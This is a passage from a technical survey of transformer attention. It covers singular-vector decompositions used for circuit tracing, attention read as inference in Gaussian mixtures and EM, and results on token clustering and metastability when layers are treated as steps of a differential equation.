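A term is large only if the query token has a large component along u_k and the key token has one along z_k. In the example, the strongest pair is u = (0.71, 0, −0.71) and z = (0.45, 0, 0.89). This pair produces the entire score of 2 between query 1 and key 3, because 0.71 × 3.162 × 0.89 ≈ 2.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, asked how many of these terms a trained head uses. They studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads and 64 terms per head. The task was to finish a sentence with the right name. In one prompt, Mary and John visit a store and John hands over a drink, so the model should name Mary as the recipient. Whenever a head put more than half its weight on one token, they discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less and counted the rest.

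The number of terms was usually at most 20 and often only 2 or 3. It varied with the head's function, as a head that attends to the previous token mainly used one term, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many because it has to compare whole vectors. Scores on unrelated text also depended on few terms. The important terms did not always have the largest singular values, so the effect is not due to the matrix having low rank.

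They used these directions to find out which earlier heads affect a later head, by measuring how much of each earlier head's output lies along the directions that the later head uses. Across 256 prompts, this gave a network of connected heads, which they compared with one that other researchers had found by altering the model's internal activations. After they kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of the heads in their network were also in the earlier network, and their network included 69% of the earlier network's heads.

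They also removed the relevant component from an earlier head's output, which reduced the model's preference for the correct name for almost all the connections they tested. Strengthening the component had the opposite effect. These interventions typically changed the length of the token vector by less than 1%. They are stronger evidence than the overlap between the networks because they test cause and effect.

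In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) explain why singular vectors might match meaningful features. They trained a small model whose tokens were sums of 20 features in 10 dimensions. A single head had to attend whenever one particular feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. After training, the head had one large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors pointed along those two features.

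They prove that this alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, the singular vectors are distorted versions of the features. When they made the features about as uneven as those in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75.

In real models the true features are unknown, so they tested a consequence of alignment, that only a few terms should explain why a head attends to one token more than the others. They subtracted the average score of the other tokens from the attended token's score and decomposed the difference. In Pythia-160M, a small language model with public checkpoints from throughout training, the number of terms needed fell during training to between 1 and 4 for heads involved in the name task.

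This count can make the terms look more concentrated than they are, because it stops as soon as the largest terms reach the total. If the terms are 5, 4, −3 and −3, they sum to 3 and the count is 1, even though the other terms are large. Franco and colleagues also used a measure that takes the size of every term into account, and found that the terms still became more concentrated during training. The effect disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values, so it depends on the directions that training produces.

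The evidence for alignment in language models is still indirect. Franco and colleagues did not compare singular vectors with independently identified features in these models, and some heads showed much less concentration than others. They also note that some singular vectors may follow directions common to many features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines the tracing method to work on individual prompts and reports that the components it isolates can often be described briefly in plain language.

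## Attention as inference in a Gaussian mixture model

The claims in the singular value account are about the values and allow any attention weights. In the mixture account, each weight is the probability that a particular key is the source of the query.

### Priors and responsibilities

A Gaussian mixture describes data that come from several sources. To generate a point, the model first picks source j with probability π_j, called the prior. It then draws the point from a Gaussian centered at k_j, with variance σ² in every direction. The density of a point q is therefore

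p(q) = Σ_j π_j N_j(q), with N_j(q) = C exp(−|q − k_j|²/2σ²),

where the constant C makes each Gaussian integrate to 1.

An observer who sees only q does not know its source, but Bayes' rule gives the probability of each one:

r_j(q) = π_j N_j(q) / Σ_m π_m N_m(q).

This probability is called the responsibility of source j for q. If the density at q is twice as high under source 1 as under source 2 and the priors are equal, source 1 has a responsibility of 2/3. With priors of 0.1 for source 1 and 0.9 for source 2, its responsibility falls to 0.18.

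### The attention weight as a responsibility

*Improving Transformers with Probabilistic Attention Keys* (2022) treats each key as the center of one source and the query as the observed point. The derivation assumes equal priors, one variance for all keys, and queries and keys of length 1. As in "Attention as kernel smoothing", each Gaussian contains a factor for the query's length, a factor exp(−|k_j|²/2σ²) for the key's length and a factor exp(q·k_j/σ²). The length factors are then the same for every key and cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

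r_j(q) = exp(q·k_j/σ²) / Σ_m exp(q·k_m/σ²).

With σ² = √D, this is the softmax attention weight.

The keys only need to have equal length, and the assumption that they have unit length fits poorly with a variance of √D. At D = 64, the scores of unit vectors lie between −1/8 and 1/8, so no key can get more than about 1.28 times the weight of another. A head with unit vectors needs a much smaller variance to concentrate on a few tokens.

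### Key length as a prior

If the keys differ in length, the factor exp(−|k_j|²/2σ²) no longer cancels, but a prior proportional to exp(|k_j|²/2σ²) cancels it. The softmax weights are therefore responsibilities for any keys and queries. The same factor separates softmax attention from a plain Gaussian smoother. *Probabilistic Transformers* (Movellan and Gabbur, 2020) had already tied the priors to key length in this way.

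For query 1 of the three-token example, with σ² = 1, the calculation is as follows. The densities leave out the constant C.

| Key | Prior | Density at query 1 | Prior × density | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.154 | 1.000 | 0.154 | 0.245 |
| (0,1) | 0.154 | 0.368 | 0.057 | 0.090 |
| (2,0) | 0.691 | 0.607 | 0.419 | 0.665 |

Key 3 overtakes key 1, the closest key, because its prior is 4.5 times as large. In this account, a token with a long key is a likely source before conditioning on the query. The preference also depends on the variance. Halving σ² to 0.5, equivalent to setting β to 2, raises key 3's prior to 0.909.

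The mixture account handles a causal mask without difficulty, unlike the regression and singular value accounts. Each query has its own mixture over the keys it can see, with priors rescaled to sum to 1 over those keys.

The match between attention and inference in the mixture model is a mathematical identity, obtained by choosing the prior to cancel an unwanted term. The derivation does not show that longer keys are more probable sources. The section "Whether the accounts of a single layer contradict one another" covers the key lengths found in real models.

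### The output as a posterior mean

In *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026), each source j also supplies information called a payload, which is random with mean v_j. If the query gives no further information about this mean once the source is known, the expected payload given the query is Σ_j A_ij v_j, the attention output. The payload does not have to be Gaussian.

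This output is also the estimate of the payload with the smallest expected squared error. Any other estimate a increases that error by the squared distance between a and the output.

Chedid also bounds the effect of wrong source probabilities. If no value vector is longer than B, the error in the output is at most 2B times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and the approximate probabilities. In the example, replacing the length-based priors with equal ones gives the plain Gaussian weights. For token 1 the distance is 0.36, so the bound is 0.72. The output changes by 0.62.

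Chedid's main addition to the earlier derivations is to separate estimating a payload from predicting the next token. A Bayesian predictor makes a prediction for each source and then averages the predictions, whereas a transformer averages the values and then processes the average. The results generally differ when the processing is nonlinear. If the processing squared its input, token 1's output of −0.42 would become 0.18, but the average of the squared values is 0.91.

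The orders give the same result if each value vector is already a list of next-token probabilities under its source. The attention output is then the complete predictive distribution. Ordinary value vectors need not take this form.

Chedid calls a representation predictively sufficient if knowing the full context would not improve the prediction made from it. A model's excess loss has two parts, the information missing from the representation and the error of the layers that turn it into a prediction. Suppose two equally common contexts have next-token probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), but the model gives both the same representation. The best possible prediction from that representation is (0.5, 0.5), which has an excess loss of 0.368 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Predicting (0.6, 0.4) instead adds 0.020 nats, which is the only part that better final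 layers could remove.

The analysis has no experiments, and Chedid leaves open when trained models meet these conditions.

### Comparison with the EM algorithm

The expectation–maximization algorithm, or EM, fits a mixture to data whose sources are unknown. Its E-step computes every center's responsibility for every data point. Its M-step then moves each center to a weighted average of the data points:

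new k_j = Σ_i r_ij q_i / Σ_i r_ij.

If the queries are the data points, the softmax over keys is the E-step. The usual M-step would then average the queries down each column of the attention matrix to get one new center per key. Attention instead averages the values along each row, which gives one output per query. In the example, the M-step would move key 3 from (2,0) to (0.59, 0.22), whereas attention leaves the keys unchanged.

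Movellan and Gabbur obtain the attention output as the M-step of a different problem, estimating the unknown value that belongs to a query. Each source j generates a query near k_j and a value near v_j, with variance τ² for the values. EM starts with a guess for the unknown value, then weights each source by how well it explains both the query and the guess. The new guess is the weighted average of the v_j.

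They recover standard attention by letting τ² grow without limit. The guess then has no effect on the weights, and EM finishes in one iteration. With τ² = 1 and their choice of priors, the guess for token 1 would go from −0.42 to −0.67 and settle at −0.82. Chedid's posterior mean does not need this limit.

Movellan and Gabbur also propose adding the ordinary M-step when the model runs. This step moves the keys toward the queries that attend to them, while a Gaussian prior of strength θ pulls them back toward their original positions. With θ = 1, key 3 would move to (1.31, 0.11) instead of (0.59, 0.22).

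Gabbur, Bilkhu and Movellan (2021) tested this in *Probabilistic Attention for Interactive Segmentation*, using a network that outlines objects in images while a person corrects it with clicks. Before any clicks, adapting the keys improved the average overlap with the correct outline by about 10 percentage points. The same framework lets the person's corrections update the values of similar pixels. A language model could not adapt its keys to all queries at once, because that would leak information from later tokens.

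An ordinary attention layer can perform the M-step if the roles are reversed, so that the centers supply the queries and the data points supply the keys. *Transformers as Unsupervised Learning Algorithms* (2025) uses this reversal in a transformer constructed to fit Gaussian mixtures. Each data point's key contains the logarithms of its responsibilities, so a softmax over the data points divides each responsibility by its component's total over all data points, as the M-step does.

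Training also uses the columns of the attention matrix. The gradient of the loss for value v_j is Σ_i A_ij g_i, where g_i is the gradient for output i, so each query's contribution is weighted by how much it attends to v_j. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) draws an analogy with EM, in which the attention weights are responsibilities and the values are prototypes. However, training does not maximize the likelihood of a mixture and lacks EM's guarantee of steady improvement. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) adds that mixture centers are lasting parameters, whereas a transformer computes its values anew for every input.

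### Moving a query toward higher density

When the values equal the keys, the output is the posterior mean of the centers, m(q) = Σ_j r_j(q) k_j. Its relation to the density follows from differentiating p. The gradient of N_j(q) is N_j(q)(k_j − q)/σ², so

∇p(q) = Σ_j π_j N_j(q)(k_j − q)/σ².

Dividing by p(q) turns each π_j N_j(q) into a responsibility, and the responsibilities sum to 1. This gives

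∇ log p(q) = (m(q) − q)/σ², or m(q) − q = σ² ∇ log p(q).

The step from the query to the output therefore points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest. The full step also never overshoots. Because the logarithm is concave, the log density at a new point q′ exceeds the log density at q by at least

Σ_j r_j(q)(|q − k_j|² − |q′ − k_j|²)/2σ².

This lower bound is largest at q′ = m(q), where it equals |m(q) − q|²/2σ². Maximizing such a bound is an M-step, this time with the query as the unknown.

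In the example, query 1 moves from (1,0) to (1.58, 0.09) if the values equal the keys. The density, without the constant C, rises from 0.630 to 0.789. The log density therefore rises by 0.22, more than the guaranteed minimum of 0.17.

*A Probabilistic Interpretation of Transformers* (Shim, 2022) gives the dot-product form of the argument, in which the weighted average of the keys is the gradient of the log of the softmax denominator with respect to q. The two forms differ by the term |q|²/2σ², whose gradient produces the −q in m(q) − q.

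A residual connection does not perform this step exactly, because it adds the output to the token, while the step adds the difference between the output and the query. If the tokens were the queries, adding the output would move query 1 to (2.58, 0.09), where the density is 0.632, almost the same as at the start. Halving the result gives the midpoint between the query and the output, where the density is 0.727, so a transformer needs some rescaling to increase the density reliably.

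The values must also be a fixed linear function of the keys. If W_V = M W_K for some matrix M, the output is M(q + σ² ∇ log p(q)). No such M exists in the example, because a linear map would give the key (2,0) twice the value of the key (1,0), but their values are −1 and 1.

The log-density formula can be used to remove noise. Suppose a query is one of several known points, each equally likely, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The posterior mean is the estimate of the original point with the lowest expected squared error, and one attention step with a Gaussian kernel computes it.

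Smart, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) study a harder version in *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes*, in which all the points in the context are noisy. Their network first moves the tokens toward denser regions in repeated small steps. It then uses each original noisy token as a query against the cleaned-up set, which requires a connection that carries the original token past all the earlier layers.

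The error on points from two Gaussian clusters approached the theoretical minimum as the context and the number of layers grew. The early layers helped most when a noisy token could have come from either cluster. "Layers as time steps of a differential equation" covers what happens when such steps are repeated.

### A mixture of keys at each position

In the basic model, each position has a single Gaussian, so the queries that select it must cluster around one point. *Improving Transformers with Probabilistic Attention Keys* removes this limit with Transformer-MGK, which gives each position M keys k_j1, …, k_jM with their own priors π_jr. The attention weight is the total responsibility of the position's keys:

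A_ij = Σ_r π_jr exp(−|q_i − k_jr|²/2σ²) / Σ_m Σ_r π_mr exp(−|q_i − k_mr|²/2σ²).

If a position has two equally likely keys at (2,0) and (−2,0), and σ² = 1, its numerator is 0.50 for a query at either key and 0.14 for a query halfway between them. A single Gaussian cannot be lower at the midpoint than at both keys, because it is always denser at the midpoint of two points than at the point farther from its center. With enough Gaussians, a mixture can approximate any bounded, differentiable density on a bounded region.

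The design is meant to replace redundant heads, since one head can respond to several kinds of query. Each of the M keys can have its own matrix, or they can all share one and differ by a learned shift to save computation. The formula uses distances instead of dot products, so long keys no longer receive a larger prior.

Training adjusts the keys by gradient descent, which the paper describes as a generalized M-step. The priors are either learned in the same way or set to the average responsibilities. A version that needs less computation keeps only the best-matching key at each position, as in k-means clustering, and can ignore the priors. The section "Whether better benchmark scores support an account" covers how the design performs with fewer heads.

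### Learned components that route information

*Gaussian Mixture Attention* (Huang and Raza, 2026) separates the Gaussian centers from the tokens. Each head has K learned components, each with a center, a variance for every direction and a prior, and these stay the same for all sequences. The unnormalized weight between query i and key j is Σ_c r_c(q_i) r_c(k_j), where r_c(x) is the responsibility of component c for x. This weight is large when the same components have high responsibility for both the query and the key.

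This is linear attention with the vector of responsibilities as its feature map. Each component stores the sum of its responsibilities for the keys and the sum of the values weighted by those responsibilities.

With two equally likely components centered at (1,0) and (0,1), each with variance 1, the weights of token 1 in the example are 0.362, 0.235 and 0.403. Softmax gives 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The layer cannot distinguish between two keys that have the same responsibilities, and its attention matrix has rank at most K.

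Training adjusts the centers, variances and priors by gradient descent on the model's task, not by EM, so they need not match the density of the queries or keys.

Huang and Raza examined the last layer of a language model with 128 components per head, using 65,536 tokens of Wikipedia text. They assigned each token to the component with the highest responsibility for it, and 104 components received at least one token. The most common type of token in a component, such as punctuation or numbers, made up 48% of its tokens on average, compared with 29% after random shuffling.

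The components are therefore somewhat related to token type, but many contain a mix of types. The analysis also averaged responsibilities across eight heads, which could hide specialization within individual heads because component 5 in one head need not correspond to component 5 in another.

*Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyzes an attention head whose tokens are themselves drawn from a Gaussian mixture, in the limit of infinitely many tokens. Each cluster contributes a linear function of the query plus a constant, and the head's output is a weighted combination of these. When the clusters have equal spread, a cluster's weight depends on its share of the tokens and on how well its center matches the query.

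If two equally large clusters have scores of 2 and −2, the head gives 98% of its weight to the first. Linear attention without normalization would combine the clusters in the same proportions for every query.

### Inferring a mixture from the context

The identity above holds whether or not the queries really come from hidden sources. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) uses a task designed so that they do. Each token in a sequence depends on one of the previous m tokens. The distance back to that token, called the lag, is random and equals g with probability λ_g. A table P(a,b) gives the probability that the next token is b if the chosen earlier token is a.

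The table is the same for every sequence, so a model can store it in its weights. The lag probabilities change from sequence to sequence, and the model has to infer them from the context. The mixture is over lags and is not Gaussian, but the responsibilities work the same way. If all lags are equally likely beforehand, the responsibility of lag g for the token y_i is

γ_i(g) = P(y_(i−g), y_i) / Σ_h P(y_(i−h), y_i).

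D'Angelo and Flammarion construct a three-layer transformer that estimates the lag probabilities:

1. The first layer uses log P as its scores and masks everything except the previous m tokens. Its softmax weights are then exactly the responsibilities, and the layer stores them by lag.
2. The second layer averages the responsibilities over the sequence.
3. The third layer multiplies the averages by a constant β and applies a softmax. The resulting attention weights are the estimated lag probabilities.

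The output layer applies the table P to the earlier tokens and combines the predictions using these weights.

This procedure is one step of mirror descent from equal lag probabilities. Here, mirror descent multiplies each probability by an exponential of its gradient, then rescales them to sum to 1. EM would instead use the second layer's averages directly as the new probabilities.

For example, in the sequence a b a b a, every token from the third onward matches the one two places back. If there are two possible lags and the table repeats the chosen token with probability 0.9, lag 2 has a responsibility of 0.9 each time. One EM step then estimates the probability of lag 2 as 0.9, and maximum likelihood gives 1. The construction with β = 2 gives 0.83, which is closer to the ideal estimate of 0.78, the Bayesian average over all possible lag probabilities, because three observations are weak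 evidence and favor a more cautious estimate.

D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that the mirror descent step, with step size 1/(m + 1), matches the Bayesian average to first order when the evidence is weak. This step size corresponds to β = 2 in the example. For longer sequences, the step size has to shrink in proportion to the length, and the averaging in the second layer does this.

They then trained three-layer transformers with one head per layer from scratch, both in the standard form and in a simplified form that keeps each layer's output separate. Both forms predicted about as well as the construction at every sequence length tested: close to the Bayesian optimum on short sequences and worse than it on longer ones. Their attention maps had the same pattern as the constructed ones, and the first layer of the simplified model learned a close copy of the table P.

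A five-layer model performed about as well as two steps of mirror descent. On long sequences, its results varied between training runs. D'Angelo and Flammarion do not claim that the model carries out those two steps.

The setup favored this solution. Training used a single fixed table, measured the error only on the last token, and used squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy loss because a softmax output does not fit this kind of mixture. The comparison also relies on matching predictions and attention patterns, without testing whether altering the responsibilities inside a trained model changes its predictions accordingly.

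## Layers as time steps of a differential equation

The previous accounts describe a single layer or the training of its weights. The differential equation account follows the token vectors through many layers. It treats depth as time, so the mathematics of moving particles can describe how the vectors change.

### A residual layer as an Euler step

A differential equation dx/dt = F(x) gives the velocity of a point at every position x. Euler's method follows the point by moving it in a straight line for a short time h, then recalculating the velocity:

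x(t + h) ≈ x(t) + h F(x(t)).

A residual layer X + F(X) is an Euler step of size h = 1 for the differential equation dX/dt = F(X). If a network instead has L layers that each add F(X)/L, the layers together cover one unit of time in L steps, and their output approaches the exact solution of the equation as L grows.

In a trained transformer, F differs between layers because each layer has its own weights, and the steps need not be small. A velocity that changes with time can represent weights that vary smoothly with depth. Most of the theorems below instead assume the same weights at every layer, as in the language model ALBERT.

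Geshkovski and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Lu and colleagues with one of the first simplified versions of this system for transformers. The feed-forward block also fits this description, because a solver can split a velocity into two parts and alternate between them, just as a transformer layer alternates between attention and the feed-forward block.

### Tokens as particles on a sphere

In the basic model of Geshkovski and colleagues, with a single head, identity matrices and token vectors of length 1, token i moves according to

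dx_i/dt = P_i( Σ_j A_ij x_j ),

where A_ij is the softmax weight for the score β x_i·x_j. P_i removes the part of the attention output that points along x_i, because that part would change the token's length and normalization would undo the change. Each token therefore slides along the sphere toward a weighted average of all the tokens, with more weight on nearby ones.

A common variant replaces the softmax denominator with the number of tokens n. This unnormalized attention is easier to analyze, and most of the theorems hold for both versions.

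### Two tokens at a right angle

Two tokens on a sphere are enough to show how strongly β affects the motion. If the angle between them is θ, each gives the other a weight of 1/(1 + e^(β(1 − cos θ))). The part of x_2 that is perpendicular to x_1 has length sin θ, so x_1 moves toward x_2 at a speed equal to the weight times sin θ. Token x_2 moves toward x_1 at the same speed. The angle therefore shrinks at the rate

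2 sin θ / (1 + e^(β(1 − cos θ))).

At a right angle, the rate is 2/(e^β + 1), or 0.54 radians per unit of time for β = 1 and 0.00009 for β = 10.

For β = 1, the angle between the tokens in the exact solution falls from 90 to 54.6 degrees after one unit of time. A single Euler step of size 1, followed by rescaling the tokens to length 1, gives 59.9 degrees. Two steps of 0.5 give 56.9 degrees, and ten steps of 0.1 give 55.0.

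The tokens take 2.9 units of time to come within 10 degrees of each other for β = 1, and about 1,130 units for β = 10. In the β = 10 case, they take 1,115 units to go from 90 degrees apart to 60, and 14 more to go from 60 to 10. If each layer counted as one unit of time, 24 layers at β = 10 would turn the tokens toward each other by about an eighth of a degree.

### The energy that falls along the motion

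The motion has an energy that depends only on the positions of the tokens:

U = −(1/(2βn²)) Σ_ij exp(β x_i·x_j).

Each token moves in the direction in which U falls fastest with respect to its own position, at a speed proportional to the steepness of U in that direction divided by the token's softmax denominator, so U falls until every token is at rest. For the two tokens with β = 1, U falls from −0.93 when they are at a right angle to −1.36 when they meet. Geshkovski and colleagues use the opposite sign, so their energy rises.

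The dot product of two unit vectors is at most 1, so U is lowest when all the tokens are at the same point. The same argument works for other weights if W_QᵀW_K is symmetric and equal to W_V. If W_V is minus the identity, the tokens repel one another and U rises.

### When all the tokens gather at one point

Although the energy always falls, the tokens could stop at an equilibrium where it is not at its lowest value. The proofs therefore have two steps. The first shows that the tokens always converge to some equilibrium, because the energy is smooth enough for a theorem by Łojasiewicz to apply, and that almost no starting positions lead to an unstable one. The second shows that every equilibrium other than a single cluster is unstable.

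Geshkovski and colleagues proved this for β below a constant divided by n and for β above a constant times n². They credit Markdahl and colleagues (2017) and Criscitiello and colleagues (2024) with proving it for all β in three or more dimensions.

| Dimension d | Inverse temperature β | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | At most 1, or at least of order n² | Almost every starting position leads to one cluster |
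| 3 or more | Any | Almost every starting position leads to one cluster |
| At least n, random start | Any positive value | The tokens approach one cluster exponentially fast |

On a circle, the condition β ≥ n² comes from the distance at which two tokens pull on each other most strongly, about 1/√β radians when β is large. Beyond that distance the pull weakens as the tokens move apart, so an equilibrium between two widely separated groups is unstable. Therefore, however the tokens in a stable arrangement are divided into two groups, some token in one group must be closer than that distance to a token in the other.

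The tokens then form a chain with n − 1 short links. If the chain is shorter than a quarter of the circle, all the tokens lie within a half circle. For 100 tokens this requires β of about 4,000. Geshkovski and colleagues left open the case where β is between 1 and order n².

Tokens that start in the same half of the sphere always end up together. Suppose some direction w has a positive dot product with every token, and let token i have the smallest one. That dot product changes at the rate

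Σ_j A_ij [x_j·w − (x_i·x_j)(x_i·w)].

Every bracket is at least zero, because x_j·w is at least x_i·w and x_i·x_j is at most 1. The smallest x_i·w therefore never decreases, and a limiting argument shows that all the tokens converge to a single point.

This proof uses only the fact that attention weights are positive, so it holds for any W_Q and W_K as long as W_V is the identity. Random tokens almost surely share a hemisphere if there are no more tokens than dimensions. With more tokens this becomes unlikely. For ten random tokens in three dimensions, the probability is 9%.

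### Infinitely many tokens

For long sequences it is easier to follow the distribution of tokens over the sphere than each token separately. If μ is this distribution, a token at x has the velocity

v(x) = P_x( ∫ exp(βx·y) y dμ(y) / ∫ exp(βx·y) dμ(y) ),

and the distribution changes according to the continuity equation

∂μ/∂t + div(μv) = 0.

The second term measures how fast tokens flow out of a small region, so the equation means that tokens move without appearing or disappearing. The velocity is 1/β times the gradient of the logarithm of the denominator, as in the log-density argument in "Attention as inference in a Gaussian mixture model".

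A finite sequence satisfies the same equation, with μ concentrated on n points. If a sequence starts close to some smooth distribution, it stays close for a while as both evolve, but the error bound grows exponentially with time. The starting error for random tokens shrinks only as n^(−1/(d−1)). Halving it takes four times as many tokens in three dimensions and more than 10^153 times as many in 512 dimensions.

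The limit also has an equilibrium that a finite sample of random tokens lacks. If infinitely many tokens cover the sphere evenly, the pulls on each token cancel and no token moves. This even distribution has the highest possible energy U. A random sample always has small irregularities, and clusters grow from them.

### Metastable states

A metastable state is an arrangement that lasts a very long time before giving way to the final one. The rates for two tokens show how such states arise. Suppose β = 10, two tokens are 20 degrees apart, and a third is at a right angle to both. The first two come within one degree of each other after about 3 units of time, while the third has hardly moved. The angle between the pair and the third token then shrinks at first by only 0.00011 radians per unit of time, and takes roughly 900 units to fall to 10 degrees.

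The system therefore has two clusters for hundreds of units of time, even though the theorems guarantee that it ends with one. A transformer with a few dozen layers would stop long before the clusters merged, so the theorems about infinite time are less relevant to real models than the arrangements that appear early and persist.

Geshkovski and colleagues saw this behavior in simulations and posed it as an open problem. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that tokens remain trapped near several clusters for an exponentially long time before they collapse to one. They also illustrated that afterward, with a suitable rescaling of time, the energy changes in steps, with long flat stretches between rapid changes.

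The metastability theorem assumes that the tokens start close to a clustered arrangement. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, point out that work by Bruno and colleagues covers the earlier phase, in which nearly evenly spread tokens form loose clusters. Those clusters are not tight enough to meet the theorem's conditions, so the two results do not yet combine into a proof covering both phases.

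### The role of the value matrix

A token alone on the sphere does not move when W_V is the identity, because its output points along the token itself. With another square value matrix, it moves according to dx/dt = P_x(W_V x) and usually turns toward the eigenvector of W_V with the largest eigenvalue. If W_V is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, a token that starts 45 degrees from the first axis is about 20 degrees from it after one unit of time.

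Each token in a sequence moves under W_V and is also pulled by the other tokens. If W_V is minus the identity, the tokens repel each other instead. Two tokens then end up at opposite points of the sphere, while larger numbers of tokens spread out. Finding the arrangements with the least interaction is related to the problem of packing spheres. Geshkovski and colleagues describe the long-term behavior in this repulsive case as largely an open question.

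Tokens can cluster even when normalization does not keep them on a sphere. Most of them then move off to infinity, but the clusters appear after dividing out the growth due to W_V. If W_V is the identity and W_QᵀW_K is positive definite, the rescaled tokens gather at the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. If the largest eigenvalue of W_V is positive and belongs to only one direction, and the queries and keys meet a further condition, the rescaled tokens gather on at most three parallel hyperplanes.

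### Causal masks

The basic model has no causal mask. Karagodin and colleagues add one, so each token is attracted only to earlier tokens. In the example with two tokens, the first stays still and the second approaches it at 0.27 radians per unit of time for β = 1, half the rate at which the two approach each other without the mask.

The motion no longer lowers a single shared energy, so the earlier proofs fail. But the first token moves independently of the others, the second depends only on the first, and so on, so a proof can treat the tokens one at a time. Karagodin and colleagues show that if W_V is the identity, the tokens collapse to the first token's initial position from almost every starting arrangement. This holds for any W_Q, W_K and β, whereas the energy argument for full attention needs special query and key matrices.

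Simulations led to conjectures for other value matrices. If the largest eigenvalue is positive and belongs to one direction ξ, the tokens should form two clusters, at ξ and −ξ. If it is positive and belongs to several directions, the tokens should form one cluster. If it is negative, the tokens should form clouds around these directions without meeting.

A small example shows where the two clusters come from. Let W_V be diagonal with entries 2 and 1, let β = 1, and let the first token lie on the first axis, where it stays. The second token joins the first if it starts within about 118 degrees of it. If it starts farther away, it moves to the opposite end of the axis, because its own motion in that direction is stronger than the first token's pull.

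In *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) prove part of the conjecture for symmetric value matrices, with weights that can change with depth. Their main theorem assumes that all earlier tokens have already converged to ξ or −ξ and that W_QᵀW_K has a special block form. Apart from one exceptional path, the next token then comes arbitrarily close to one of the two points at a series of ever later times, which is weaker than converging to that point. They acknowledge that trained transformers are unlikely to satisfy the assumptions exactly.

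They also prove that the largest eigenvalue must be positive. Suppose W_V has −1 and −1.5 on its diagonal, β = 10 and the first token is again on the first axis. The first token now repels the second at close range, while the second token's own motion draws it toward the axis. If the second token starts 45 degrees away, it settles about 23 degrees from the first.

Causal masks also make it easier to predict where metastable clusters form. The pull between tokens fades quickly beyond a distance of about 1/√β, so a token that starts far from all earlier ones barely moves and becomes a center around which later tokens cluster. Karagodin and colleagues compare this to Rényi's parking problem, in which cars arrive at random places on a street and park only if there is room.

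They prove how long such centers last on a circle with identity matrices. If β = 64, for example, a tenth token that starts at least 45 degrees from the first nine moves less than 4 degrees in 1,700 units of time. In a simulation with the same β and 200 tokens, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and remained at time 500.

The number of centers grows as β^((d−1)/2), or as √β on the circle. Other tokens provably converge to the centers if the centers are held fixed, but the proof doesn't establish how quickly. The centers could therefore drift before the other tokens arrive, and a full proof of metastability for causal attention is still missing.

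### Low temperature and general weights

In *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime*, Alcalde, Riedl and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that W_Q, W_K and W_V are the identity. They study infinitely many tokens with full attention and large β, and assume that the initial distribution has tokens everywhere on the sphere.

Let B = W_QᵀW_K. As β grows, a token at x puts nearly all its weight on the tokens with the highest score x·By. On the sphere, that score is highest at y = Bᵀx/|Bᵀx|, so the equation becomes

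dx/dt = P_x( W_V Bᵀx/|Bᵀx| ).

The tokens no longer affect one another, and the matrix W_V Bᵀ determines where each one goes. If this matrix is symmetric, each token moves to the nearest unit vector in the space spanned by the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalue. For example, if the eigenvalues are 5, 5 and 1 along the three axes, a token at (0.6, 0, 0.8) ends at (1, 0, 0). The tokens in this example gather on a circle but need not form separate clusters.

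For finite β, Alcalde and colleagues bound the distance between the actual distribution and this limit by the sum of two terms. Leaving out constant factors, these are

√(log(β + 1)/β) · e^(Ct) and e^(−ct),

where C and c are positive constants that depend on the weights and other features of the setup. The second term shrinks as the tokens approach the limit. The first is the error from treating β as infinite, and it grows with time. The bound is therefore useful up to times of order log β, which is a short window. Raising β from 100 to 10,000 only doubles it.

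The early phase depends on the weights. With identity matrices, every direction has the same eigenvalue, so the tokens are already at their limits and stay nearly still, as the two tokens did at β = 10. With other weights, the tokens can quickly lose some of their dimensions before any slow merging begins.

In simulations, a later phase depends only on W_V. In one simulation, the tokens first gathered on a circle set by W_V Bᵀ, then moved to the two opposite points along the top eigenvector of W_V. Alcalde and colleagues conjecture that, for some weights, the token distribution converges to an eigenspace of W_V.

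### Feed-forward blocks

In *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026) add the feed-forward block that the basic model omits, which gives each token an extra velocity that depends only on its own position. They restrict the block's weights so that the combined motion still has an energy. Their main analysis uses infinitely many tokens, unnormalized attention and W_V = ±I.

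Adding a feed-forward block changes the possible equilibria. Under attention alone, an even distribution over the sphere is an equilibrium, and in the repulsive case it is the one with the lowest interaction. If the block uses ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, every equilibrium on a circle consists of finitely many points, except for some special weights. In higher dimensions, the corresponding equilibria occupy zero area on the sphere. With smooth activation functions, similar results hold for stable equilibria.

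Repelling tokens can therefore also form clusters, but their size is limited. On a circle with large β, no group of two or more points within 1/(2√β) radians of one another can hold more than about 57% of the tokens in a stable equilibrium. Álvarez-López and colleagues conclude that repelling tokens cannot all collapse to one point.

When tokens attract each other, the energy is still lowest when they form a single cluster. Under attention alone, the cluster has the same energy at every location; adding the feed-forward block determines which location has the lowest energy. These results describe where tokens can come to rest, but not how long they take to get there or whether they pass through metastable states.

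### Random weights in every layer

The remaining assumption is that every layer has the same value matrix. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each layer its own random value matrix, as at the start of training. Its entries are independent with mean zero, and W_Q and W_K stay fixed.

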